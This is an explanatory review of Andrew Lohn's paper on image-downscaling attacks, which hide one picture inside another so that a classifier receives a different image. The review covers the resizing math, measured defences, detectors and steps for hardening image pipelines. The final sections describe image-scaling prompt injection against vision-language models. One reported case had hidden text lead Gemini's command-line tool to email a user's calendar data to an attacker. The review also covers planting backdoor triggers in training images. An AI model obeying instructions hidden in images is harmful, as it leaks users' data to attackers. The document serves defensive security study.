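# Andrew Lohn's "Downscaling Attack and Defense": how image resizing can deceive machine vision, and how to secure it

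## How one image can hide inside another

A downscaling attack, or image-scaling attack, deceives machine vision with a picture that turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. Image classifiers, the programs that name what a picture shows, mostly work on small inputs of one set size. Cameras and websites supply large pictures of every size, so a vision system usually has to shrink them first. Someone who knows how the shrinking works can arrange a large picture so that a person sees one thing and the classifier receives another. Andrew Lohn's *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (October 2020), a short paper written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this weakness and ways to fix it.

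The paper's main example is a photograph of a sloth, 3744 by 6660 pixels. When TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, shrinks it with default settings to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size for the image classifier InceptionV3, the result is a picture of a shark. The classifier correctly labels this smaller image as a shark. The deception happens earlier, in preprocessing, the steps applied to an input before it reaches the model.

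### What happens when software shrinks a picture

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each holding one number for brightness or three for colour, usually between 0 and 255. Most classifiers of the 2010s accept only one grid size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, found a fixed input size in all nine popular models they examined: 32 by 32 for an early digit reader, 224 by 224 for VGG16 and several others, and 299 by 299 for the Inception models. A self-driving model from Nvidia took 200 by 66, and none of the cameras Nvidia recommended for it produced pictures of that size. Fixed sizes have since become less common, as the security firm Trail of Bits noted in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), but the software around newer models still often shrinks pictures.

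Software shrinks an image by computing a small grid of numbers from a large one. The scaling ratio is the source width (or height) divided by the target width (or height). Going from 2000 pixels to 299 along each side gives a ratio of 6.69, so each new pixel replaces a patch of about 45 old ones, nearly seven along each axis.

The software may not use all of those 45. The kernel width is the number of source pixels along one axis that contribute to each new pixel. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give TensorFlow's kernel widths as 1 for nearest-neighbour scaling, which simply copies a pixel, 2 for bilinear interpolation and 4 for bicubic interpolation, which fits a smoother curve. These widths stay the same however large the source picture is. When the scaling ratio exceeds the kernel width, the software skips some source pixels, which then have no effect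 on the result. Quiring and colleagues show that the share of source pixels that affect the result is at most the product of the two kernel widths divided by the product of the two scaling ratios. If an attacker doubles both sides of the source picture, that limit falls to a quarter of its previous value.

Skipping pixels can distort an image even when nobody intends it. If an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, keeping every second pixel produces solid black or solid white, depending on where the counting starts. This is aliasing, the appearance of false patterns when samples of a signal are too far apart. Under the Nyquist-Shannon theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, or several different signals will fit the same samples equally well. A downscaling attack exploits that ambiguity. The attacker chooses the values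 of exactly the pixels the software will sample, which is why Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as "targeted aliasing".

The standard remedy is antialiasing, which widens the kernel when shrinking an image so that each new pixel averages many source pixels. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, explain that the kernel should widen in proportion to the scaling ratio, but that many common implementations keep it fixed. Lohn illustrates the difference by shrinking a 100 by 100 image to 5 by 5. Without antialiasing, a given new pixel is the average of only four source pixels, while antialiasing draws on a wide patch of source pixels and gives each one very little weight. TensorFlow's default settings leave antialiasing off, which is why they turn the sloth into a shark.

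### Bilinear interpolation along one axis

TensorFlow's default method is bilinear interpolation. It computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest four source pixels, two along each axis. To find those four, one lays the small grid over the large one and works out where the centre of each new pixel falls. Count pixels from zero, and let N be the length of the source and I the length of the target along one axis. In the form that Lohn's procedure uses, new pixel i falls at:

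position = (i + 0.5) × N / I − 0.5

The halves are there because a pixel's centre lies half a pixel in from its edge. Rounding the position down gives one source pixel and rounding it up gives the next. The same calculation on the other axis gives another pair, and the two pairs cross at four source pixels. Here is one axis going from 2000 pixels to 299:

| New pixel | Position on the source axis | Source pixels read | Their weights |
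|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 2 and 3 | 0.16 and 0.84 |
| 1 | 9.53 | 9 and 10 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| 2 | 16.22 | 16 and 17 | 0.78 and 0.22 |
| 298 (the last) | 1996.16 | 1996 and 1997 | 0.84 and 0.16 |

The software ignores source pixels 4 to 8, 11 to 15, and so on along the axis. An attacker could paint them any colour without changing the downscaled image. The software reads 598 of the 2,000 pixels along each axis, which amounts to 357,604 of the image's four million pixels, or 8.9 per cent. The sloth photograph is larger, with scaling ratios of 12.5 and 22.3 on its two sides, so the same number of pixels makes up only 1.4 per cent of it. The other 98.6 per cent can stay as they were in the original photograph.

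The weights depend on distance, so at position 2.84, pixel 3 counts for more than pixel 2 because it is much nearer. The third equation in Lohn's paper mistakenly omits the final subtraction of half a pixel when computing the weights, which would give −0.34 and 1.34 for the first new pixel in the table. A worked example in the documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* confirms that the subtraction is needed. When five pixels shrink to three in that example, the first new pixel takes two thirds of its value from the first source pixel and one third from the second, whereas the printed equation would give one sixth and five sixths. The error doesn't affect the attack, because Lohn sets all four source pixels to the same value and both sets of weights add up to one, so the weighted average is that value either way.

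### Planting the shark

Lohn calls the picture that people see the big image, the hidden picture meant for the machine the small image, and the file that holds both the combined image. The procedure starts with a copy of the big image. For each pixel of the small image, it finds the four pixels in the copy that the resizer will read and overwrites them with the small image pixel's value. This takes about a dozen lines of pseudocode. The altered pixels form a regular grid that can be seen by zooming in, but there are so few of them that they are hard to notice at ordinary viewing size.

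This simple method changes the large image more than it has to. When a 2000 by 2000 picture is shrunk, one of the four source pixels for the new top left pixel carries 71 per cent of the weight (0.84 times 0.84), so an attacker could make most of the change there and barely alter the other three. Lohn acknowledges that the weights may matter in subtler attacks. Xiao and colleagues had already automated a similar approach in 2019. Their program searches for the smallest overall change to the large image that still produces the wanted small image within a set tolerance.

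The attack predates both of these papers. Lohn credits its discovery to *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), by Xiao, Li and colleagues, a group from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities. They prepared a picture of sheep measuring 224 by 672 pixels and gave it to a sample program that comes with Caffe, another machine-learning library. The program shrank the picture to 224 by 224 for its classifier, which labeled it "white wolf". The classifier labeled a second sheep picture as a lynx, and the group made handwritten digits change in the same way.

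Only one side of the sheep picture shrinks, by a ratio of exactly 3, so the position formula always gives a whole number (1, 4, 7 and so on). Bilinear interpolation then copies one pixel in three along that side and drops the other two. Xiao and colleagues therefore described the attack in the reverse order to Lohn, starting with the wolf and drawing sheep in the pixels that the software discards, which they called "camouflaging regions". Lohn remarks that the 2017 paper demonstrated no defences. It suggested some, such as refusing pictures of the wrong size or checking whether the colours change sharply after shrinking, but reported no tests of them.

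### Why the shark appears at only one size

The planted pixels line up with the sampling grid of only one target size. If the software shrinks the sloth to 300 by 300 instead of 299 by 299, the distance between sampling points along the longer side falls from 22.27 source pixels to 22.20. The two grids coincide at one edge of the picture but drift apart by 0.07 of a pixel at every step, and after about 27 steps they no longer share any source pixels. By the far edge they have drifted a whole step and coincide again. Shark pixels can therefore get through only where the grids coincide on both axes, which is in the four corners. In Lohn's test images, the telltale pixels appear in the corners when the image is resized to one pixel above or below the intended size.

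At sizes well above 299, the traces of the shark are even fainter and may vanish. This helps the attacker because people often view pictures on screen at a size smaller than the original but much larger than the classifier's input, and they too see a sloth. At sizes below 299, many shark pixels appear in the result. Lohn leaves open whether they would alert a person or a second vision program.

Each target size has its own grid, so one file can hide more than one picture. Lohn added the boat from the film *Jaws* to the combined sloth and shark, placed so that it appears at 224 by 224, the input size of VGG16. The boat takes up at most another 0.8 per cent of the photograph. A few of its pixels overwrote the shark's, so bits of boat are visible in the shark's belly on close inspection. Otherwise the three pictures don't interfere with each other. A person sees a sloth, InceptionV3 receives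 a shark and VGG16 receives a boat.

### What the attacker must know

An attacker needs to know the target system's resizing method and the size to which it shrinks pictures. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, its training data or the features it relies on. The resizing method and target size are seldom secret, because well-known models have published input sizes and the common libraries offer only a handful of resizing methods.

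If a system hides both settings, an attacker can still find them by trial and error. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues worked out a procedure for doing this with commercial image-recognition services. They considered 100 possible input sizes, two software libraries and three resizing methods, for a total of 600 combinations. Each test image held four hidden pictures (a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat), and each picture would appear only under one combination. If the service labeled the image "zebra", the attacker knew it was using the zebra's combination. At four combinations per image, 150 images cover all 600, and the search took a few minutes.

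The attacker also has to get the file to the resizer intact. The planted pixels must fall exactly on the sampling grid, so a website that resizes uploads before passing them on would normally spoil the alignment. Systems that use images directly from their own cameras are also harder to reach, though Xiao and colleagues warned in 2017 that an attacker might compromise the camera.

### How it differs from other ways of fooling a model

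The attack's outcome resembles that of an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses that term for an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. An adversarial example exploits the way a model has learned to tell things apart, so the classifier still receives a picture of a sloth, altered slightly to change its answer. In a downscaling attack, the classifier receives an ordinary picture of a shark. Quiring and colleagues observe that training the classifier to withstand adversarial examples would not help, because it already correctly classifies the picture it receives.

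In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, later causes a wrong answer. According to NIST, such attacks require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use, whereas Lohn's attacker supplies only the input. Lohn therefore calls the work on backdoors unrelated. That is fair for the attack in the paper but too strong in general, because image scaling can also help plant a backdoor. Quiring and colleagues describe how an attacker can hide a trigger in a training picture so that it appears only after shrinking, when people no longer inspect the picture. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) examines this combination.

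Combining images this way resembles steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file. Lohn thinks the technique would make poor steganography because other methods hide information far better. Steganography is also meant for a recipient who shares a secret decoding method, whereas a downscaling attack uses the victim's own resizing software to decode the hidden image without the victim knowing it is there.

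Most of these examples show people a harmless image and give the machine a different one. Lohn points out that dissidents could do the reverse, posting a picture that looks contentious to human readers while an automated censor receives a harmless one. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) found that WeChat, the most popular chat app in China, filters pictures in its Moments feed with two algorithms, one that checks for sensitive text and another that checks for visual similarity to pictures on a blacklist. Lohn did not try the idea on WeChat or any other censor. It could work only against a filter that shrinks pictures with a vulnerable method, and the dissidents would have to know or discover the target size.

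## How well the attack and the defences work

Lohn describes downscaling attacks as almost certain to work on any classifier with a vulnerable resizer, and the defence as trivial for anyone who knows about the threat. To test both claims, Lohn drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures for training and comparing classifiers. Lohn resized each photograph twice, to 2000 by 2000 pixels for a big image and to 299 by 299 for a small one, then paired big and small images at random, never pairing a photograph with itself, to make 1,000 combined images.

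Two classifiers then labeled the pictures. The attack targeted InceptionV3, while VGG16, which has a smaller input size, was included to show how the attack affects a model it did not target. Lohn resized the pictures in TensorFlow, first with the default settings and then with antialiasing. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the classifier's first choice is the right label. Every combined image has two labels, one for each picture in it, so Lohn scored the classifiers against both. ImageNet's labels come from 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.001.

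| Pictures | Antialiasing | InceptionV3, big image | InceptionV3, small image | VGG16, big image | VGG16, small image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | 0.869 | 0.002 | 0.713 | 0.001 |
| Combined | Off | 0.002 | 0.866 | 0.343 | 0.000 |
| Clean | On | 0.850 | 0.002 | 0.690 | 0.001 |
| Combined | On | 0.821 | 0.003 | 0.677 | 0.001 |

With antialiasing off, InceptionV3 recognises the big image no more often than chance, and the hidden image almost as well as an ordinary one. With antialiasing on, it recognises the big image 82.1 per cent of the time and the hidden image almost never.

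VGG16 did not recognise the hidden pictures, which appear only at InceptionV3's input size. Its accuracy on the big image still fell by half, because some planted pixels survived the resizing and left specks of another picture in the result. Lohn thinks an attacker could reduce this loss by tuning where the pixels are placed, but did not test this. An attacker might well want to reduce it, since a sudden drop in a second classifier's accuracy could reveal the attack. Antialiasing restores most of the lost accuracy, bringing VGG16 back to 0.677.

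On clean pictures, the defence lowered InceptionV3's accuracy by 1.9 points and VGG16's by 2.3, probably because antialiasing blurs the picture slightly. Lohn adds that antialiased resizing can be orders of magnitude slower for large images, but gives no timings. Quiring and colleagues timed several defences on 2,000 images. One of these, area scaling, which takes the plain average of all the source pixels in each block, was much slower than nearest-neighbour scaling. But even the filters they designed themselves, described below, took only slightly more than a tenth of the time that VGG19, a network similar to VGG16, needed to process a picture. Safer resizing therefore adds little to the total processing time of a system that runs a large neural network on every image.

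### Why antialiasing works

With antialiasing on, TensorFlow replaces the average of four pixels with what its documentation calls a hat or tent filter, which widens with the scaling ratio. Along one axis, a source pixel's weight is greatest at the centre of the new pixel and falls linearly to zero r source pixels away, where r is the scaling ratio. A source pixel at distance d therefore has a weight of about (1 − d/r) / r.

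The attacker has planted two pixels along this axis, one on each side of the centre. If one lies at distance a, the other lies at distance 1 − a, and their weights add up to:

(1 − a/r) / r + (1 − (1 − a)/r) / r = (2 − 1/r) / r

The distance a cancels out, so the exact position of the new pixel makes no difference. The same sum applies to the other axis, and multiplying the two gives the share of the new pixel that the four planted pixels control:

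share = (2 − 1/r)² / r²

Without antialiasing, the four planted pixels determine 100 per cent of the value of any new pixel away from the edges of the picture, whatever the resizing ratio. With antialiasing, their share is 7.7 per cent at a ratio of 6.69, as in Lohn's experiment, and about 1 per cent at a ratio of 20, as in Lohn's illustration with a 100 by 100 image. It is 1.3 per cent for the sloth photograph, whose two sides shrink by different ratios. Even at 7.7 per cent, changing all four planted pixels from black to white would brighten the new pixel by only about 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

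Antialiasing also removes the advantage an attacker usually gets from a larger source image, because doubling the image's width and height now cuts the planted pixels' share to roughly a quarter.

Planted pixels meant for neighbouring new pixels fall near the edge of the tent and add, on average, 1.3 points to the 7.7. The downscaled picture is therefore about 91 per cent big image and 9 per cent small image. This is consistent with the remaining loss of accuracy in the table. With antialiasing on, InceptionV3 scored 0.850 on clean pictures and 0.821 on combined ones, and VGG16 scored 0.690 and 0.677. Lohn also attributes these losses to small-image pixels blurring into the big image. The losses amount to 29 and 13 pictures out of 1,000, so their exact sizes shouldn't be given much weight.

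### What people notice, and what a better attacker can do

Lohn built every combined image for the unprotected resizer, so the experiment does not test an adaptive attacker, who knows about the antialiasing and designs the image around it. Lohn argues that such an attacker would have to alter the source picture extensively, but did not test this. Lohn also did not ask anyone to look at the combined images. The changes may be easier to see in these than in the sloth photograph, because the planted pixels make up 8.9 per cent of each test picture, more than six times their share of the photograph.

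Quiring and colleagues had examined both questions in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (August 2020). They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier recognised the hidden picture and people did not notice it. To test the first condition, they made 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures, with scaling ratios from 2 to 10, and checked how VGG19 labelled them. To test the second, they showed attack images to 36 people and asked what was in them. Participants could choose one or more of three answers: the visible picture's subject, the hidden picture's subject and something unrelated. The attack passed if a participant chose only the visible subject.

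The attack met both conditions against the ordinary settings of TensorFlow and OpenCV, another common imaging library, once the ratio was high enough. Above a ratio of 5, most of the images went unnoticed. Lohn's ratio of 6.69 is in that range, but the result does not directly apply to his attack, because Quiring and colleagues used a program that minimizes the changes, while Lohn's simpler method completely overwrites all four pixels.

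Quiring and colleagues' results for Pillow, a Python imaging library, are the best available evidence on how Lohn's defence would fare against a more determined attacker. Pillow's bilinear method uses the same kind of widening tent filter as TensorFlow with antialiasing on. When they built attack images specifically for Pillow's method, 87 per cent still fooled the classifier. But the participants spotted the hidden picture every time, because the filter uses so many pixels that the attacker has to change enough of them to make the picture visible.

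Antialiasing stops an attacker from hiding the manipulation from people, but the attacker can still control what the classifier receives. Lohn's figure of 0.003 for hidden pictures makes the defence look more effective than it is, because it comes from images made for a different resizer. Still, losing the disguise defeats the purpose of the attack, since an attacker who doesn't mind people seeing the shark can simply upload a picture of one.

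Quiring and colleagues then tried to disguise the attack again. Against Pillow, they let the attack change two pixels freely and all the others only slightly, and tested 120 image pairs with each of two resizing methods. The classifier no longer recognised the hidden picture in any of the bilinear cases. It recognised the hidden picture in only one of the bicubic cases, and in that case the picture was plainly visible.

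The original attack does not apply to area scaling, so "Downscaling Attack and Defense" tests two versions of a different one. The first spread small changes over all the pixels in a block until their average reached the value the attacker wanted. The second pushed individual pixels to black or white until the average came out right, which usually meant changing about half of the pixels and never fewer than 28 per cent. Both versions always fooled the classifier, but the picture they were meant to hide was always visible. Choosing a visible picture that already resembled the hidden one did not help enough. These experiments don't prove that no better attack exists, but the results are consistent with how area scaling works. It counts every source pixel equally, so there are no pixels that the scaling ignores and the attacker could use to keep the original picture.

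### Restoring the original picture

Area scaling and Pillow leave traces of the planted pixels in the downscaled image, as Lohn's antialiasing does. Quiring and colleagues found that these traces no longer make the classifier classify the image as the hidden picture, but can still make it mislabel the visible one. So they designed a filter that removes the planted pixels before resizing.

The defender knows the resizing method and the target size, and so can work out exactly which source pixels the resizer will read. The filter replaces each of them with the median, or middle value, of the pixels in a surrounding window. The window is twice as wide and twice as high as the distance between sampling points, and the filter leaves out any other pixels in it that the resizer will read. The replacement values therefore come only from pixels that an ordinary downscaling attack has no reason to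 change. A few extreme values barely move a median, so an attacker must change about half of the window to control it.

With the filter in front of a vulnerable resizer, VGG19 gave at least 99.6 per cent of the attack images the same label as the original pictures. The filter left its labels unchanged for about 99 per cent of unaltered pictures. This looks better than antialiasing, but Lohn counts correct labels, while Quiring and colleagues count how often the classifier keeps its original answer.

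Another attack targeted the median filter itself, altering the surrounding pixels until the median matched the planted value. The filter withstood this until the attack could change about 40 per cent of the pixels in each window, and changing even 20 per cent left obvious marks. The filter's main drawback is speed, because the computation per picture grows with the square of the scaling ratio. A faster variant picks a random pixel from the window instead of computing the median. It recovered the original answer for 88 to 98 per cent of the attack images, depending on the resizer.

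### Who tested defences first

Lohn's paper, dated 9 October 2020, does not cite this work, although it had come out two months earlier. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues had suggested several untested defences, including bicubic interpolation, but Quiring and colleagues showed that the attack also works on the bicubic methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow at high enough scaling ratios. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, from March 2020, already describes two published detection methods and mentions that preventive defences exist. Lohn's remark about the lack of defences in the 2017 paper is true, but readers could easily conclude from it that nobody else had tested any either.

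Lohn's experiment adds a measurement of how TensorFlow's antialiasing option affects accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. Quiring and colleagues tested area scaling, Pillow and their own filters, but not this option. The measurement is useful to someone who already runs TensorFlow and would rather change a setting than install a filter.

### Detecting an attack

Lohn also calls the attacks trivial to detect, because a Fourier transform reveals the regular grid of planted pixels. The transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, and a repeating pattern appears as isolated bright peaks in a plot of the waves' strengths. Lohn shows this in an example but does not build a detector or measure how often one would be wrong.

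Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, did both in the same month. They called the August paper the only earlier study of defences. Their peak-counting detector raises an alarm if it finds more than one bright point in the central part of the plot. A second detector shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. A third replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby and makes the same comparison. They chose the alarm thresholds on one image collection and tested the detectors on 1,000 untouched pictures and 1,000 attack images from another. Peak counting was right 98.9 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the three detectors was right 99.9 per cent of the time, or 99.8 per cent when the thresholds were chosen using only untouched pictures.

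A later test did not reproduce the result for peak counting. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared 19 variants of detectors across three imaging libraries, using 585 untouched pictures and 585 attack images for each resizing method. Peak counting scored 50 per cent, no better than chance. It raised no false alarms, so it must have missed every attack. They note that ordinary pictures can also contain several peaks, for example from a car's radiator grille, but that would explain false alarms better than misses.

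Detectors did better when they used the source and target sizes, which the defender already knows. These sizes determine where an attack's peaks must fall, which is at multiples of the target size from the centre of the plot. If the software will shrink a 2000 by 2000 picture to 299 by 299, the peaks fall 299, 598 and 897 steps from the centre in each direction and at combinations of these distances, making 48 points in all. One detector measures how strong the waves are around these points. Another measures how far the brightest point in each region lies from the expected one. The table compares their accuracy with that of other detectors, first when the attack replaces the whole picture and then when it changes only a small patch, as it would to hide a backdoor trigger in training data.

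| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Small patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of peaks from expected points | 100.0% | 81.0% |
| Strength at expected points | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Apply the median filter and compare | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Filter and compare patch by patch | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Peak counting | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Detection is as easy as the paper suggests for the attack Lohn describes, which replaces the whole picture and does not disguise the grid. An attack that changes only a small patch is harder to detect because most of the picture is unchanged.

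The detectors that look best in the table do worse against an attacker who adapts to them. Adding decoy peaks to the attack images cut the distance detector's accuracy to 62 per cent, and 99 per cent of the images still fooled the classifier, though they lost some brightness and contrast. Weakening the waves at the expected points worked against the strength detector but also made more of the attacks fail.

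Detectors that compare pixels should be harder to fool. Enlarging a picture uses all of its pixels, so a shark that appears after shrinking will remain when the picture is enlarged again, and comparing it with the original will expose the shark. Quiring and colleagues based this conclusion on that reasoning, the libraries' code and the 2020 tests of the median filter, not on new attacks. They recommend using both kinds of detector together, alongside a defence that prevents the attack. Detection can reveal tampering with a collection of images, which safer resizing alone cannot do.

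Most defences against image-scaling attacks are weaker when the attacker also targets the model. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) tested five defences in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* and found that four stop an attack on scaling alone but leave weaknesses that a combined attack can exploit.

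## Checking and securing an image pipeline

To secure a system against downscaling attacks, a defender has to find each place where software shrinks images, read the software's settings, test what it actually does, and replace anything unsafe.

### Find every resize

A website may make a smaller copy of an uploaded picture to save storage, and the model's preprocessing may shrink that copy again. The first resize may spoil an attack built for the second, but some systems shrink only pictures above a certain size, so an attacker can upload one small enough to avoid the first resize.

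A pipeline can also resize the same upload in more than one way. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) examined a model that shrinks each picture by a factor of 2 to make nine tiles and by a factor of 6 to make a thumbnail of the whole. A defender would have to check both resized versions.

A defender can't tell which code resizes the images from the name of the machine-learning framework alone. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues found that Caffe used OpenCV, PyTorch used Pillow and TensorFlow used its own code. Lohn mentions an alternative version of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, that replaces Pillow with OpenCV for speed. This change brings back the weakness. For each resize, the defender should therefore record the library and its version, the resizing method, the antialiasing setting, the target size and the largest picture the system accepts.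 The defender should record the same details for the software that prepares training pictures, since an attacker can use image scaling to hide a backdoor trigger in them.

### Read the settings

Lohn listed which common libraries were vulnerable by default in 2020. The table sets that list beside later documentation.

| Library | Lohn's list, 2020 | Later documentation | Safer choice for shrinking |
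|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | Vulnerable | Bilinear, antialiasing off | Turn antialiasing on, or use area scaling |
| Keras | Not listed | Bilinear, antialiasing off | Turn antialiasing on |
| OpenCV | Vulnerable | Bilinear, no antialiasing option | Area scaling |
| scikit-image | Antialiasing on | Check the installed version | Leave antialiasing on |
| Pillow | Harder to attack | Kernel widens for bilinear and bicubic | Bilinear or bicubic |
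| torchvision | Less vulnerable, because it used Pillow | Antialiasing on since version 0.17 | Bilinear or bicubic, antialiasing on |

TensorFlow's resizing function still has the two defaults that Lohn called vulnerable, bilinear interpolation and antialiasing turned off, unchanged since TensorFlow 2.3, the version current when Lohn wrote. Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, has its own resizing function with the same defaults, according to TensorFlow's documentation and Posit's documentation of Keras for the R programming language.

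OpenCV has no antialiasing switch, and its default method, bilinear scaling, is vulnerable to the attack, so the programmer has to choose another. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* says that a shrunken picture will generally look best with area scaling, which the code calls INTER_AREA.

According to PyTorch's *Resize*, torchvision used to always antialias Pillow images in bilinear or bicubic mode, but by default it did not antialias tensors, the arrays of numbers that PyTorch computes with. The same line of code could therefore be safe in one program and vulnerable in another. Version 0.17 turned antialiasing on by default for tensors too. The developers said they wanted the two to be consistent and did not mention security. Programs that run an older version, or that explicitly turn the option off, still need checking.

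None of these switches protects nearest-neighbour scaling, because both TensorFlow and torchvision ignore the antialiasing option when a program uses it.

### What Pillow really does

Lohn's paper wrongly says that Pillow resists downscaling attacks because it shrinks pictures in a series of steps, and it treats antialiasing in one step as a separate and perhaps more secure technique. According to the release notes for Pillow 2.7.0, which came out years before the paper, bilinear and bicubic scaling had previously used a fixed number of source pixels (2 by 2 and 4 by 4), but that version switched them to a kernel that adapts to the scaling ratio. The notes add that programmers no longer needed to reduce pictures in several steps to maintain quality.

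Quiring and colleagues confirmed this by reading the source code. They give the following kernel widths, where r is the scaling ratio and Lanczos is a sharper method that uses more pixels than bicubic:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2r |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4r |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6r |
| Area | r | r | r |

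At the downscaling ratio of 6.69 in Lohn's experiment, OpenCV's bilinear method uses 2 source pixels along each axis for each output pixel, while Pillow's uses about 13. OpenCV's Lanczos method uses 8, so it skips no pixels at that ratio, but it gives the outer ones very little weight. An attacker can therefore still control most of the result by changing the few in the middle.

The mistake matters for two reasons. First, a programmer who copies the supposed Pillow method into OpenCV, by shrinking in steps, gets protection only if the steps are small. Halving a picture with bilinear interpolation averages every pixel, but any larger reduction in one step skips some. Second, not every method in Pillow is safe. Its nearest-neighbour method still reads only one pixel for each output pixel, and in version 6.0 this was the default for programs that called Pillow directly. The 2.7.0 release notes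 suggest switching to it for speed where quality matters less, so a defender should check whether old code uses it.

### Test the resize itself

Measuring what the resizer does is more reliable than checking its settings, because another layer of software may override them. Lohn also points out that a malicious designer can make a safe pipeline vulnerable as easily as an honest designer can secure a vulnerable one.

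The test behind Lohn's antialiasing illustration, which used a 100 by 100 image, works on any resizer. Lohn turned on a single source pixel, shrank the image and noted the brightness of one particular pixel in the smaller image. Repeating this for every source pixel maps how much each one contributes to that pixel.

This would take four million resizes on a picture of 2000 by 2000 pixels. But the common libraries shrink a picture along one axis and then the other, so the defender can light a whole column at a time and then a whole row at a time, which takes 4,000 resizes.

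Lighting whole lines rather than single pixels also avoids a false alarm. At a ratio of 20 with antialiasing on, even the central source pixel supplies only 1/400 of the new pixel's value. Turning it from black to white brightens the result by 0.64 on the 0 to 255 scale, and most of its neighbours' contributions round to zero, so a safe resizer would seem to ignore most of the picture. A whole column supplies up to 1/20 of the value, or almost 13 steps, which survives rounding. For bicubic and Lanczos scaling, the background should be grey, because some of their weights are negative and the darkening they cause would not show on black.

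The results to look at are how many columns of the original image affect no new pixel, and the largest share of a new pixel's value that comes from any one column. When TensorFlow shrinks a width of 2000 pixels to 299 with default settings, 1,402 columns have no effect, and some of the others supply nearly all of a new pixel's value. With antialiasing or area scaling, every column has some effect and, away from the edges, none supplies more than about 15 per cent.

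The tests should cover more than one image size, because some resizing methods behave differently at certain scaling ratios. Quiring and colleagues found that when the ratio is an odd whole number, OpenCV's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods just copy single pixels. In the version of TensorFlow they studied, this happened at every whole-number ratio. They did not see it in Pillow. For a 299-pixel input, the tests should include 897 pixels, a ratio of 3, as well as the largest size the system accepts.

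The test image should go through the code actually in use and enter after the step that decodes uploaded files, because JPEG compression would smear a single bright line. If the test runs automatically with every software update, it will also catch a change to a default setting.

### Choose a defence

A system can prevent resizing attacks by refusing any picture that isn't already the size the model needs, as Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2017. This turns away almost every ordinary photograph, so it suits a factory camera better than a public website. A limit on upload size is less drastic but has to be tight to do much good. Bilinear interpolation with a fixed kernel begins to skip pixels at downscaling ratios above 2, so for a 299-pixel input the limit would be 598 pixels, far below what a phone camera produces.

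If the library offers antialiasing, turning it on is the smallest change. It is slower, and it lowered the accuracy of Lohn's two classifiers by about 2 points. Other models may lose more or less, so the defender should measure accuracy on the system's own pictures before and after turning it on.

Area scaling is the natural choice in OpenCV, and Quiring and colleagues recommend it generally, as long as the later steps can tolerate its equal weighting of all pixels. That weighting can blur away structure that a classifier needs to recognise an object. Area scaling also reads every pixel, which may take too long for a real-time system. If a vulnerable method has to stay, the median filter described earlier can clean the image before it is resized.

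For an ordinary classifier, antialiasing or area scaling is probably enough. In the tests so far, attackers who overcame averaging could no longer hide the second picture from people.

### Instructions hidden in pictures

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Because it can read words in a picture, an attacker can use an image for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the model's input. The model may follow them as if they came from its user.

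In August 2025 Trail of Bits reported that an image-scaling attack had delivered hidden instructions to Google's Gemini models through their web interface, programming interface, a command-line tool, the developer site Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The attack also worked on Genspark, another company's service. In one demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a picture that looked harmless, and the hidden text led the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

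Resizing was only part of the problem. The command-line tool had no preview, so the user never saw the picture the model received. Vertex AI Studio displayed only the full-size picture. The model also had access to the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects applications, and the configuration approved every action without asking the user.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a system must alter a picture, it should always show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The company also advises that text in a picture should never be able to trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. It considers this kind of safeguard the strongest because it also limits the damage from prompt injections that don't involve images.

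The company advises against relying on a search for the least vulnerable resizing algorithm, because it says scaling attacks are not restricted to the three common ones (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic). It published no success rates, so its results don't show how much antialiasing would have helped in these products. A vulnerable default is still worth replacing. But the tests that support antialiasing and area scaling covered attempts to replace a whole picture unnoticed, and an attacker who only needs a model to read one sentence may succeed with a less complete replacement.

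### Text that survives averaging

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, studied pictures that reveal text when shrunk, even if the resizer averages pixels properly. They used an image generator to make 300 textured scenes, such as woven fabric or dense foliage, each with an instruction worked into it. They gave each scene to four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash) at 512 by 512 pixels and again at a smaller size, and asked what text it contained. They counted an attack as successful if the model detected the instruction only in the smaller picture.

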